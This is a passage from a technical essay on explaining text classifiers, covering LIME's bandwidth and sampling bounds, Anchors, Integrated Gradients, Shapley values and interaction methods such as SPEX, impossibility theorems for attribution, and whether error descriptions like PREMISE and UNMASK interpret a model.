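Mardaoui and Garreau proved that LIME behaves sensibly on two kinds of simple model. For rules based on the presence of a few words, it gives large weights to those words and small ones to the rest if it uses enough altered copies of the text. For linear models, a word's weight is about 1.36 times the product of its coefficient and its TF-IDF value, a measure that is high for words frequent in the text but rare elsewhere. The result for linear models assumes a large bandwidth, but it matched experiments at the default bandwidth.

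They also proved that if a model is the sum of two others, the weight LIME gives each word is the sum of its weights in the two parts, apart from random variation. This is useful for random forests, which average the outputs of many decision trees. The proofs leave out a step that people often use, in which LIME first narrows the text down to a few words.

These guarantees don't settle how to choose the bandwidth, a setting that most users never see. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's experiments, the word "came" had a negative weight, counting against the prediction, at a bandwidth of about 0.1, and a positive weight above 0.2. This can happen when a word has one effect while the text is nearly intact and another once many words are missing, since a small bandwidth gives more influence to the nearly intact copies. The researchers know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth and consider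 the default unsatisfactory in many respects.

Random sampling is another source of variation, because each run of LIME deletes different words. Mardaoui and Garreau calculated how many copies are enough to make the weights stable. Leaving out constants, for a classifier that outputs a probability, the number is

n = d⁹ × e^(10/ν²) × log(8d/η) / ε²

Here d is the number of distinct words in the text. With this many copies, the weights are within distance ε of their long-run values, except with small probability η. Because of the ninth power, doubling the number of distinct words multiplies the required number of copies by at least 512.

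For a text with 30 distinct words and the default bandwidth, the first two factors alone come to about 6 × 10⁸², far more than the default of 5,000 copies. The bound is sufficient but not necessary, so 5,000 copies may still be enough. The theorem doesn't guarantee this, and the evidence for it comes from experiments. In one, the researchers ran LIME 100 times with default settings on a review with 35 distinct words, and the weights stayed close to their theoretical values. A user can check a particular text by running LIME several times and comparing the weights.

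A small bandwidth also makes the w's less stable. At 0.05, a fifth of the default, a copy with half its words missing has a weight of about one in 28 million, so most of the 5,000 copies contribute almost nothing. *GLIME* (2023) identifies these tiny weights as a cause of LIME's instability. The program applies a penalty that pulls all the w's towards zero, and when the copies' weights are this small, the penalty dominates the result. *GLIME* proposes sampling mostly from copies near the original instead of sampling widely and then giving distant copies little weight.

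The default number of copies is also 5,000 in DIANNA's *Source code for lime_text*, but only 100 in Interpreto, another library for explaining text models. Two people who both report "LIME with default settings" can therefore have explanations that differ greatly in stability.

In *LIME-LLM*, Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) use only 20 copies. They have a language model replace words instead of deleting them, so that the copies read naturally. The replacements are meant to keep the classifier's answer the same in half of the copies and change it in the other half. The researchers compared the resulting weights with the words people had marked as important. On film reviews, their method scored 0.68 and ordinary LIME about 0.51, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

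That comparison doesn't show that the new weights are more faithful to the classifier. If a classifier relies on a shortcut, a faithful explanation should include words that no person would mark. The test also included only texts that the classifier got right, so it gives little evidence about how well the weights explain mistakes. Testing on classifiers with known rules, like those of Lopardo and Garreau, would be a better way to measure faithfulness. The original LIME study did something similar with models that used at most ten words per text, and LIME found over 90% of those words.

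### What an explanation costs

LIME's running time is easy to predict because, by default, it queries the classifier 5,000 times for each text, regardless of length. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues did this in less than three seconds on a laptop for a random forest of 1,000 trees. With a model that takes a tenth of a second per query, it would take more than eight minutes unless the queries ran in parallel.

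The number of queries Anchors needs varies much more. For a review of 30 different words, the first round has 30 candidates. If the program keeps ten of them, the second round has up to 245 pairs. With only ten copies per candidate, the two rounds take up to 2,750 queries.

The program then has to confirm with, say, 95% confidence that the winning anchor's precision is at least 95%. If the anchor never fails, 59 copies are enough, because an anchor with a precision below 95% would go through 59 copies without a failure less than 5% of the time. If the true precision is 96%, it takes a few thousand copies to distinguish it from 95%.

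Lopardo and Garreau's timings are consistent with this. On film reviews, LIME averaged 0.7 seconds and Anchors 34 seconds. The standard deviation for Anchors was 165 seconds, so a few reviews must have taken many minutes.

The number of queries matters most when someone wants to explain many predictions. Running LIME on 1,000 texts takes five million queries. Searching for error conditions on the same texts takes 1,000 queries, one per text, but also requires the correct label for each.

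LIME is better for seeing which words influenced a prediction, including those that counted against it, and this is how it revealed that the newsgroup classifier relied on message headers. Anchors is better for showing how few words of a text are enough to produce the prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues gave Visual7W, a model later studied with PREMISE, a photograph of a dog and the question "What animal is featured in this picture?" It correctly answered "dog", and the anchor was the single word "what". The model also answered "dog" to "What floor is featured in this picture?", so it was making little use of the question, which the correct answer alone did not reveal.

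### Why thousands of explanations do not add up to a short one

The obvious way to summarise LIME's explanations of every prediction in a dataset is to average each word's weights, but positive and negative weights can cancel out. If "not" has a weight of +0.4 in half the reviews that contain it and −0.4 in the other half, its average is zero, the same as for a word that the classifier ignores. Averaging the absolute weights would show that "not" matters, but wouldn't show when it raises the classifier's score and when it lowers it.

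Ribeiro and colleagues select explanations instead of averaging them. For LIME, they score each word's importance from its weights across all the texts. They then repeatedly pick the text whose explanation adds new words with the highest total importance. For Anchors, they pick the anchors that together apply to as many cases as possible.

A small set of anchors can work well on tables. For a model that predicts whether released prisoners will be arrested again, an average anchor applied to about 5% of cases, but ten well-chosen anchors together applied to about half. A column such as "prior convictions" has a value for every prisoner, so one condition can cover many people. Most words appear in few texts, so an anchor made of words usually covers much less. For example, Anchors produced thousands of rules for the name-recognition model.

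*Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (2023) describes a way to find the words that most often serve as anchors across a collection of texts. The method reduces the computation from hours to minutes or seconds, so time is no longer the main obstacle. However, it ranks only single words, so it can't include combinations such as "not" with "bad". The paper leaves combinations to future work because there are so many more candidates.

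A more basic difficulty is that an anchor with a precision of 95% allows exceptions without showing where they are. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of answers on other inputs that the prediction alone left open. They prove that anchors with a precision below 100% are uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. Such a tree can have its exceptions anywhere, so it can give any combination of answers on a finite set of other inputs and still match the anchor.

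Collecting more anchors doesn't help, as long as there are finitely many and they don't overlap. Anchors become informative if their precision is exactly 100%, or if the user knows that the tree has a limited depth. The proofs cover tables of numbers, not text, and concern what a user can conclude with certainty. A thousand anchors could still be evidence that some behaviours are much more likely than others, which Günther and colleagues leave to future research.

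## Why text limits explanations built from input words

Using more altered copies of the input makes LIME's weights more stable, but four other problems would remain even with unlimited computing time. They come from text itself or from trying to give each word a single number. A method can avoid one of these problems and still have the others.

### Nothing lies between two words

A gradient measures how fast a model's output changes when one number in its input changes slightly. Words can't change slightly, so gradient methods for text use the embeddings inside a neural network, which are made of numbers that can change by any amount. These methods need access to the network's internals, so they can't be used on a black-box classifier.

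Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, is a widely used method of this kind. It compares the text with a baseline, an input meant to carry no information, such as a row of padding symbols. For each number j in the embeddings it computes

attribution of j = (xⱼ − bⱼ) × average slope of the output in direction j

where x is the text, b is the baseline, and the average runs along the straight line from b to x. A word's score is the sum over the numbers in its embedding.

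The averaging corrects a fault of the plain gradient. Suppose the output rises from 0 to 1 over the first half of the line and then levels off. The slope at the text itself is zero, which wrongly suggests that the words don't matter, but the average slope along the line includes the whole rise.

But the line passes through points that are not words. The point halfway between "good" and padding, for example, is a list of numbers that the model never received in training. Sanyal and Ren (2021) argue in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* that slopes at such points are a poor guide to how the model treats real words. They replace the straight line with a bent path. Starting from "good", their method finds a nearby word, adjusts that word's numbers so that each one moves steadily towards the baseline, and repeats from there.

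The bent path generally gave better explanations than the straight one in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. The exception was RoBERTa on long film reviews, where the straight path did better on all three tests even though the bent path reduced the average distance to the nearest real word from 0.71 to 0.48. Sanyal and Ren also tried two ways of choosing the nearby words, and the one that stayed closer to real words did slightly worse on average. So staying close to real words is not enough to make an explanation better. One reason may be that all the words in a text move at once, so the text halfway along the path is a string of near-words that nobody would write.

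Later papers differ on how much the straight-line path harms Integrated Gradients. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports that the method performs poorly on large language models because much of the path passes through points unlike the model's training data. *GrAInS* (2025) found it the most reliable of the gradient methods tried on such models. Both could be right, since the best of several gradient methods may still perform poorly.

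The choice of baseline also matters. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) lists zeros, padding, a mask symbol, and the average of all embeddings as options. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes a good case for the mask symbol in models that learn by filling in masked words, because these models have learned to treat it as missing information. Their training covers both the baseline and the input, but not the points on the line between them.

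*Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* (Melamed and Caruana, 2023) describes another difficulty, which concerns gradients. People usually can't translate a gradient's direction into a change of word, so they tend to rank words by the gradient's size alone. Size can mislead because real texts occupy a small part of the embedding space, and gradients that point out of this part tend to be large and to depend mostly on the network's random starting values. In the film reviews used in the paper, each text had 32,000 numbers, but about 6,000 dimensions captured almost all the variation.

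Melamed and Caruana's remedy is to train several networks on the same data, ignore words with very large gradients, and keep the words whose gradients the networks agree on. For one negative review, this selected "poor story" and "impossible plot", whereas choosing by gradient size alone had selected neutral words. The filter is sensible, but a few example texts are weak evidence that it works in general.

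Berman, Merritt and colleagues (2026), in *What You Read is What You Classify*, shrink embeddings instead of moving them towards other words. They train a second network to give each token, or unit of input, a value between 0 and 1, and multiply the token's embedding by that value. An "apple" at 0.25 still points in the direction of "apple" but has less influence. They tested this on DNA, with six letters per token, and a classifier that names the organism's group at three levels:

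| Input | Superkingdom | Phylum | Genus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sequence | 99.1% | 97.4% | 71.7% |
| Tokens shrunk by the mask | 98.4% | 95.5% | 69.9% |
| Values rounded to 0 or 1 | 76.4% | 52.6% | 40.9% |

The mask seems to preserve what the classifier needs until its weights are rounded. The low-weight tokens must therefore have carried a good deal of information, and a reader who looked only at the high-weight ones would overestimate their importance. The gaps left by rounding are probably not the main cause, because accuracy was also low when the researchers cut out the high-weight stretches and classified them separately. A method for English text would have the same rounding problem when presenting its results, because people can't read a word at a quarter of its weight.

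### Deleting words produces unfamiliar texts

LIME and Anchors remove or mask whole words, so they avoid points between words. For the review of the soup and bread, LIME might produce the copy "soup bad the good". The classifier still has to label this copy, although it was trained on ordinary reviews.

A common objection is that the model's confidence might drop because the altered text is strange, not because the word is missing. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, consider this objection too weak because, for a particular trained model, removing the word undoubtedly caused the output to change.

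Hase and colleagues argue that these explanations can mislead people. Someone who reads that "good" was important assumes this reflects what the model learned from its training data. But when an explanation relies on the model's answers to texts unlike any it has seen, the training data do not fully determine those answers. They also depend partly on the random numbers the model started from and on settings its designers chose. Hase and colleagues use a borrowed term, social misalignment, for this gap between what an explanation shows and what people think it shows.

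One example is a model that learns to classify single words as positive or negative. To explain its answer for "good", a program replaces the word with a mask symbol, so the input is now only that symbol, which the model never saw in training. If the model gives "good" a 95% probability of being positive and happens to give the mask symbol 50%, "good" appears to add 45 points. A second model, trained on the same data from a different random start, could learn the same thing about "good" but give the mask symbol 90%, in which case "good" appears to add only 5 points.

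To see which ways of removing words cause the least trouble, Hase and colleagues trained ten copies each of two models, BERT and RoBERTa, on two tasks. One task was to judge the sentiment of film reviews, and the other was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random and measured accuracy:

| Way of removing a word | Result |
|---|---|
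| The model's attention skips the word | One of the two best |
| A mask symbol takes its place | One of the two best |
| The word disappears and the rest close up | Up to 4.7 points below skipping, for RoBERTa on film reviews |
| Zeros replace its embedding | Up to 10.5 points below the mask symbol, for BERT on film reviews |
| A language model fills the gap in many ways, and the program averages the answers | Often more than 10 points below the best |

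LIME usually deletes words, which is not one of the better settings. The last row is harder to interpret. Hase and colleagues use accuracy to measure how familiar the altered texts are to the model, but filling the gap in "The soup was ___" with "awful" can produce a normal sentence whose correct answer differs from the original's. The low accuracy in that row may therefore partly reflect changed meanings rather than unfamiliar text.

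One solution is to also train the model on texts with missing words. Each training text gets a copy with the same label that keeps only 5% to 50% of the words, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets. It raised accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points and removed most of the difference between the ways of deleting words.

Training on gaps also changed how well explanations scored. A common test keeps only the words an explanation selects and measures how far the model's confidence falls. On the sentence-pair task, even a random search found small sets of words that left ordinary models as confident as before, but with models trained on gaps, confidence fell by about 15 points. The ordinary models had seemed easier to explain because fragments that make them extremely confident are easy to find.

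Training on text with words removed is the best solution for someone building a model. It doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing black box, because retraining produces a different model. It may also teach the model odd associations: if only "soup" and "bad" remain from "The soup was not bad", the model still learns to call the fragment positive.

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, looked for other influences that have nothing to do with the task. They trained BERT and a newer version, ModernBERT, on strings of 20 symbols with random labels. Since there was nothing to learn, an unbiased explanation should rank each position first equally often. They measured the departure from this on a scale from 0 to 1. These are the results for three of their six methods on strings of full stops and commas:

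| Method | Position bias with BERT | Position bias with ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| LIME | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.11 | 0.16 |

With ModernBERT, the plain gradient gave much more importance to the start of the string. Integrated Gradients was more balanced but gave more importance to full stops than to commas. Some of this bias may reflect the networks themselves, since a network trained on random labels may well react most to the first symbol. But the methods gave different results for the same networks, so at least some of them must add bias of their own. ModernBERT's explanations tended to have less position bias than BERT's but more bias towards particular symbols, so using a newer model did not solve the problem.

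In a second experiment, the models had a real task, recognising statements about causes, and did it almost perfectly. Each text contained three sentences, which the researchers put in all six orders. The explanations for BERT leaned slightly towards the last sentence, especially in texts without any causal statement. The biases were mostly much smaller than with random labels, so the first experiment is best read as a warning about cases where the input gives a model little evidence for its prediction. In the random-label experiment, two standard tests that delete words gave every method a score near zero, so they did not single out the plain gradient.

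### One number per word cannot show how words combine

Many attribution methods use Shapley values, which come from the theory of how to divide a payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee applied them to classifiers in 2017 under the name SHAP. As *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) explains, each word counts as a player, and its value is its average contribution over every order in which the words could enter the text. For a text with n words,

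φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the value of word i, S runs over all sets of the other words, |S| is the number of words in S, and f(S) is the model's output when only those words are present.

Two classifiers receive the two-word review "Cheap, delicious" and output 1 for "recommended" or 0 otherwise. One outputs 1 only if both words are present, and the other outputs 1 if at least one is.

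| | Both words needed | Either word enough |
|---|---|---|
| "Cheap" enters first | "cheap" adds 0, "delicious" adds 1 | "cheap" adds 1, "delicious" adds 0 |
| "Delicious" enters first | "delicious" adds 0, "cheap" adds 1 | "delicious" adds 1, "cheap" adds 0 |
| Shapley value of each word | ½ | ½ |
| Output after deleting "cheap" | 0 | 1 |

The explanations are identical, but deleting a word changes only the first classifier's answer. With ten words instead of two, each word would get 0.1 in both explanations. Deleting any one of them would change the first classifier's answer, while the second's would change only when all ten were gone. Better computation can't fix this, because the values are already exact and involve no sampling or choice of bandwidth.

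You, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-of-Parts*, ask how wrong such a list of numbers has to be. They delete every possible set of words, compare the real change in output with the sum of the deleted words' numbers, and add up the errors. If both words are needed and their numbers are a and b, the three errors are |1 − a|, |1 − b| and |1 − a − b|. Without the absolute values,

(1 − a) + (1 − b) − (1 − a − b) = 1

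whatever a and b are. The errors must therefore total at least 1. You and colleagues' general proofs use the same idea, known as linear-programming duality: they combine the errors so that the unknown numbers cancel and an unavoidable amount remains.

They prove lower bounds of this kind for deleting words when a rule needs all of d words, and for adding words to an empty text when a rule adds up two overlapping combinations, such as "not bad" and "not expensive". They conjecture that the bounds grow exponentially, based on curves fitted to the bounds they computed for 2 to 20 words.

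A direct calculation supports the conjecture for a rule that needs all d words. When d is even, the best choice is to give each word 2/d, and the total error is then C(d, d/2) − 1, where C is the binomial coefficient.

| Words needed | Possible deletions | Smallest total error | Average error per deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 251 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 184,755 | 0.18 |

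The total error grows rapidly with the number of words because there are more possible deletions, even though the average error falls. The average is even smaller with two overlapping combinations. For 18 words, giving every word a score of zero leaves a total error of 128 over 262,144 sets of words. You et al. conclude that models built from single features are fundamentally incapable of handling high-dimensional data, which is a stronger claim than these figures support.

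However, the average hides the case readers care about most. With 20 necessary words, each gets 0.1, which suggests that deleting one would lower the output by 0.1, when the output would actually fall from 1 to 0.

### Scores for groups of words

The natural response is to score combinations of words as well as single words. You et al. prove that if a rule is a sum of m combinations, m groups are enough to remove all the error. A rule that needs both of two words takes one group, with a score of 1. A rule that needs either word takes three: 1 for each word and −1 for the pair, so that having both doesn't count twice. The number of groups can grow quickly, and a rule that needs any one of ten words takes 1,023.

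Sum-of-Parts is also the name of a system that uses this result. It selects up to 20 groups, each with a fifth of the text's tokens, has an existing model classify each group, and adds up the weighted answers. On questions about a passage, BERT alone had an error rate of 31.8%, and the system had 36.6%. The system's explanations describe exactly how it reaches its answers, but it is a new classifier, and less accurate than BERT. BERT also has to classify a fifth of a text at a time, which brings back the problem of unfamiliar texts.

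Other methods keep the original model and measure interactions. For two words, the interaction is

f(both) − f(first only) − f(second only) + f(neither)

The interaction between two words is the classifier's output with both words, minus its output with each word alone, plus its output with neither. This is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 when both words are needed and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 when either is enough, so it distinguishes the two classifiers, whereas Shapley values are the same for both. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes an extension of Shapley values, the Shapley-Taylor index, that also scores larger groups of words. Scoring them all is difficult because there are so many, with about 75 million groups of five in a set of 100 words.

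*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) avoids checking every combination of words by assuming that only a few matter. It masks words in patterns taken from error-correcting codes, which engineers use to recover messages from noisy signals. Each important combination leaves a recognisable trace in the model's answers, which SPEX decodes to find the words involved. This works for texts of up to about 1,000 words. In "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that assign one number per word give "never" and "fails" positive scores, while SPEX identifies them as a double negative.

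To test an explanation, Kang and colleagues used it to predict the model's output on 10,000 new random maskings of the same text. SPEX's predictions were up to 20% better than those of methods that give each word a single score. They also gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, and it answered wrongly 92.1% of the time. Shapley values attributed the error mostly to the word "trolley". SPEX found a harmful combination of both occurrences of "trolley" with "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was answering the famous version of the puzzle. This is a more useful clue than the single word, although it comes from only one prompt.

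SPEX needs about 20,000 queries for a text of 100 words, four times LIME's default. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced this about tenfold in *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that when a large combination of words matters, most of the smaller combinations inside it usually matter too. Decision trees are good at finding such nested combinations, so *ProxySPEX* trains a set of trees to imitate the model on masked copies of the text and then reads the combinations off the trees.

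These methods largely solve the problem that one number per word hides combinations, as long as few combinations matter. But their explanations are not easy to read. ProxySPEX needed around 200 terms to describe the model's behaviour on a film review, and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that working through interactions by hand is slow.

A single interaction score can also be ambiguous. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) points out that a negative score may mean that two features can replace each other or that one switches the other off. Suppose a classifier calls a text positive if it contains "good" without "not". For "not good", the interaction is 0 − 0 − 1 + 0 = −1, the same score as when either word alone is enough for a positive label. A reader also needs each word's own score to tell the two cases apart.

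Evidence that the combinations match human reasoning is also limited. Kang and colleagues compared them with sentences people had marked as necessary for answering a question. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that these marks form a flat list, so they can't confirm how the parts combine. SPEX and ProxySPEX also mask words to get their data, so they don't solve the problem of unfamiliar texts.

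### The impossibility theorems

Even if words did not interact, an attribution might not be enough to answer the reader's question. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) study methods with two properties that many people consider desirable, completeness and linearity. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output over the baseline. They call a method linear if, for any model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its contribution were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

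Suppose someone wants to know whether a loan model's score would rise or fall if an applicant's income went up slightly. They may use any rule they like to decide this from the attribution. Let p be the rule's chance of being right on the rising model where it does worst, and q the same for falling models. The main theorem implies that

p + q ≤ 1

A coin flip achieves this, with p and q both equal to ½. So no rule is guaranteed to beat guessing unless the user knows more about the model. The theorem applies to neural networks and to any other class of models that includes certain piecewise linear functions.

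The proof works because the attribution depends on the baseline, which may be far from the applicant. Take two models whose only feature is income. Both give a score of 0.6 at an income of $50,000 and 0.2 at the baseline of zero, but at $50,000 one model's score rises with income and the other's falls. Completeness makes both attributions 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. More generally, Bilodeau and colleagues fix any behaviour near the applicant and bend the model further away to give the attribution any value they choose. Linearity extends the construction to models with many features.

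The theorem covers continuous inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues state that they could prove it in the same way for discrete features with more than a few values, though with heavier notation. A word that is either present or absent has only two values, which leaves no other values at which the model's behavior could be changed. In a one-word text, a complete attribution with an empty text as its baseline equals the change in output when the word is removed, which is what a reader would want to know. The theorem therefore doesn't show that attributions fail when the features are the presence or absence of words.

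Explanations built from input words can still fail for a different reason, as "cheap, delicious" shows. Any complete method that treats the two words alike must give each ½ under both classifiers, so the numbers don't show whether deleting "cheap" changes the prediction. The theorem may also apply to Integrated Gradients, because embeddings are continuous, but it would then concern slight changes to an embedding, which don't correspond to replacing one word with another.

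Bilodeau and colleagues ran their experiments on tables and images, not text. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing at identifying whether to raise or lower a feature, or whether the model was sensitive to it. Plain gradients and LIME could do better on simple tables, but on images every method was about as good as guessing. The paper also includes a proof that the plain gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes, but this helps little with text because words can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts.

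They advise deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model repeatedly to find out. *Shapley in Context* (2026) partly follows this advice by preferring Shapley values, which switch whole words on and off, to Integrated Gradients for text. A more direct way to test whether the newsgroup classifier relies on "Posting" would be to delete the header line that contains it from a few hundred posts and count how many predictions change. Since 78% of the training posts lacked that word, the altered posts would probably still resemble the training data.

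## Whether knowing where a model fails explains the model

Someone who decides in advance what they want to know about a classifier may only want to know where it fails. Whether the answer also interprets the classifier is a further question. Hedderich and colleagues call the patterns that PREMISE finds an interpretable description, and one can argue for this in four steps:

1. To interpret a model is to be able to say how it will behave.
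2. An error description says where the model will fail on new inputs.
3. The failures show what the model has not learned.
4. So an error description interprets the model.

### Testing the premises

The first premise has a good deal of support. Simulatability is the degree to which a person can correctly predict a model's outputs when given its explanations, and *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) traces the idea to work from 2016. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) cites a similar view, that a method is interpretable if a user can predict its results correctly and efficiently. Efficiency matters because a second copy of a model predicts all of the model's answers, but nobody would call the copy an interpretation.

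There are two ways to test such predictions. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, and predicts what the model will do when the input changes.

An error description helps with forward simulation, though how much depends on the task. Someone who knows that an email is spam and that a spam filter got it wrong can work out that the filter answered "not spam". But if a model is wrong about "How many ducks are in the picture?", its answer could be "two", "seven" or "brown". The description helps less with counterfactual simulation. A list of past errors gives no evidence that the model would do better if someone reworded the question to avoid "how" and "many", though a reader might expect it to.

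The second premise is only partly true, because an error condition gives a probability and usually covers only some of the errors. In the earlier example, a model gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong, including 40 of the 50 that contain a certain word. Someone who always predicts that the model will be right is correct 800 times. Predicting an error whenever the word appears raises that to 830, but misses the other 160 errors.

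The third premise is the weakest. A model can fail because a photograph is too blurry for anyone to read, or because its label is wrong. It can also succeed without having learned the task. Three thought experiments separate these problems.

### Two models with the same errors

Suppose two models get exactly the same questions wrong but follow different rules internally. PREMISE uses only the questions and whether the model answered each one correctly. This input is identical for both models, so PREMISE must return the same description for both, and that description can't be used to tell which model follows which rules.

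Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) came close to building such models in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* They trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, to accept or reject strings of parentheses. Two rules fit the training data equally well. The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many opening as closing parentheses. The nesting rule also requires each closing parenthesis to match an earlier opening one. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, and every model reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings of the same kind.

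The researchers then tried 1,000 strings with equal numbers of each parenthesis in an invalid order. Of the 270 models, 66 accepted all of them, as the counting rule requires, while 28 rejected at least 90% of them, roughly as the nesting rule requires. Another 18 had picked up a cruder rule and looked only at the first symbol. Many of the rest fell somewhere in between. These four strings show how the rules differ:

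| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | First-symbol rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | accept | accept | accept |
| `((()` | reject | reject | accept |
| `())(` | accept | reject | accept |
| `))((` | accept | reject | reject |

The first-symbol rule gets about half of the invalid training strings wrong, but the 18 models made almost no mistakes on familiar strings, so they can't have been using the rule there. They used it only on new strings, and no description of their errors on familiar data could have shown any sign of this.

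A defender of error descriptions can reply that the models had the same errors only on the strings that someone had tested, and that `))((` was enough to tell many of them apart. This reply is fair, and it changes what the thought experiment proves. If two models agreed on every possible input, their inner differences would not affect their behaviour, though they might still matter to someone who wanted to repair or retrain them. In practice, people test a tiny share of the possible inputs. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that a finite set of behavioural tests cannot separate two hypotheses that agree on every test. Records of a model's internal states might separate them if the computations differ systematically, but the paper does not claim that present tools can guarantee this.

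### A model with no errors to describe

Suppose the header word "Posting" had appeared in every newsgroup post about atheism and in none about Christianity. A model that used only this word would classify every held-out post correctly, so its error description would be empty. The error description would also be empty for a model that had learned to tell the two subjects apart.

PREMISE also looks for patterns that go with right answers, so it can sometimes catch undeserved successes, as it did with the questions about who took a photo. But it needs some wrong answers for comparison, because if a model is right every time, no word is more common among its right answers than among all its answers.

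*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which even a careful human judge would find no error. A program translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish as "El doctor perdió un estetoscopio". Spanish requires a gender and the English sentence doesn't give one, so the masculine form is correct whether the program chose it because masculine is the default in Spanish or because most doctors in its training data were men.

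More outputs could help here too. If the program made nurses feminine and doctors masculine in otherwise identical sentences, that would suggest it was using the profession to choose the gender. But someone would have to suspect a problem before making that comparison, and a list of errors would give them no reason to suspect one.

### A model whose errors belong to the labels

Suppose a model was trained on data in which people marked "Wall Street" as a name wherever it appeared, but the labellers of a new collection mark it only when it means the actual street. The model would then be wrong, according to the new labels, whenever a sentence uses the phrase for the finance industry. "The sentence contains *Wall* and *Street*" would be an excellent error condition, with a large gap that persists on held-out sentences. If someone relabelled the sentences by the old rule, it would no longer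 be an error condition, even though the model had not changed.

Something similar happened in the study of names in text. Hedderich and colleagues found patterns such as "Wall" with "Street" and the possessive "'s", both of which the new collection's labelling rules treat differently. Another pattern was the codes that stand for brackets, which pointed to a difference in how the two collections had been prepared. These findings were useful, but they described the relationship between a model and a dataset and did not show that the model lacked some ability.

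An error description predicts, imperfectly, where the model's answers will differ from the labels, as long as new inputs and labels come from the same source as the old ones. That is enough to interpret the model's reliability on data from that source. But the description doesn't identify the rule the model follows, or distinguish a model that has learned the task from one that relies on a shortcut.

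### What each kind of account needs

Input-level explanations have different gaps, partly because they start from different materials:

| | Error description | Input-level explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | One for every input | None |
| Runs of the model | One for every input | 5,000 for one text with LIME's usual default |
| Question it can answer | On which inputs is the model often wrong? | Which words did this answer depend on? |
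| Question it can't answer | Why is the model wrong there? | How often is the model wrong on texts like this one? |
| Shortcuts that give right answers | Easy to miss | May show up among the important words |
| Faulty labels | Can create or hide a condition | No effect |

Extra runs of the model cannot make up for missing labels, because only labels show which of its answers are right, and extra labels cannot replace runs when the aim is to learn how the model would respond to an altered sentence.

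In the thought experiments, LIME would do well on the newsgroup model, since deleting "Posting" would change the model's answers. A change in the labelling rules wouldn't affect LIME. It would do less well on the parentheses, because it gives each symbol a number, and those numbers can't express a rule about the symbols' order.

### Conditions that accompany errors and features that a model relies on

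In visual question answering, errors are associated with questions that contain both "how" and "many". The model may be unable to count, the phrase may confuse it, or people may tend to ask "how many" about crowded photographs, which are difficult whatever the question. Each of these would produce the same error condition.

Changing one thing at a time could separate the possible causes. If the model also fails on "What is the number of ducks in the picture?", the phrase "how many" is not the problem. If it does well on "how many" questions about pictures with a single object, the crowded photographs are a more likely cause, although counting to one is also easier than counting to nine.

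A condition that reliably accompanies errors is enough for a person who wants a warning, but a developer who wants to remove the errors needs to know what produces them. For example, rewording the questions in the training data would do little for a model that can't count.

The reverse occurs with shortcuts, which a model can rely on although they accompany very few errors.

### How UNMASK tests what a model relies on

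In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) present a method for finding shortcuts and checking that a model uses them. They test it mainly on natural language inference, in which a model decides whether the second of two sentences follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). They studied BERT and RoBERTa, both trained on MNLI, a large collection of such sentence pairs.

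A language model reads batches of training pairs without their labels and proposes surface patterns. For each pattern, it writes a description and a line of code that returns true or false for any pair. Another language model checks the code against the description, and the first rewrites it if necessary. For MNLI, this produced 625 candidates, and removing duplicates and faulty code left 172.

Because the conditions are executable, checking whether a text meets one does not depend on judges, who may disagree. But the code does not always match its label. For example, the feature named "contradictory absolute terms" returns true whenever exactly one of the two sentences contains "never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere". It therefore returns true for "He ate nothing" and "He was hungry", which do not contradict each other. Readers need to see the code to know what the researchers tested.

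The program next looks for features associated with a particular label. It splits a sample of 5,000 pairs into two parts, tests every feature on one part, correcting for the number of tests, and keeps only those that pass again on the other. It measures the strength of each association with an odds ratio, the odds of the label when the feature is present divided by the odds when it is absent. Of the pairs with a negation word in the second sentence, 53% are contradictions. In a sample with equal numbers of each label, this and the other published figures imply that about 28% of the remaining pairs are contradictions. The odds are 0.53/0.47 ≈ 1.13 and 0.28/0.72 ≈ 0.39, so the ratio is about 2.9, close to the 2.86 that Ravuru and Srivastava report. The program passes the ten highest-scoring features to the next stage.

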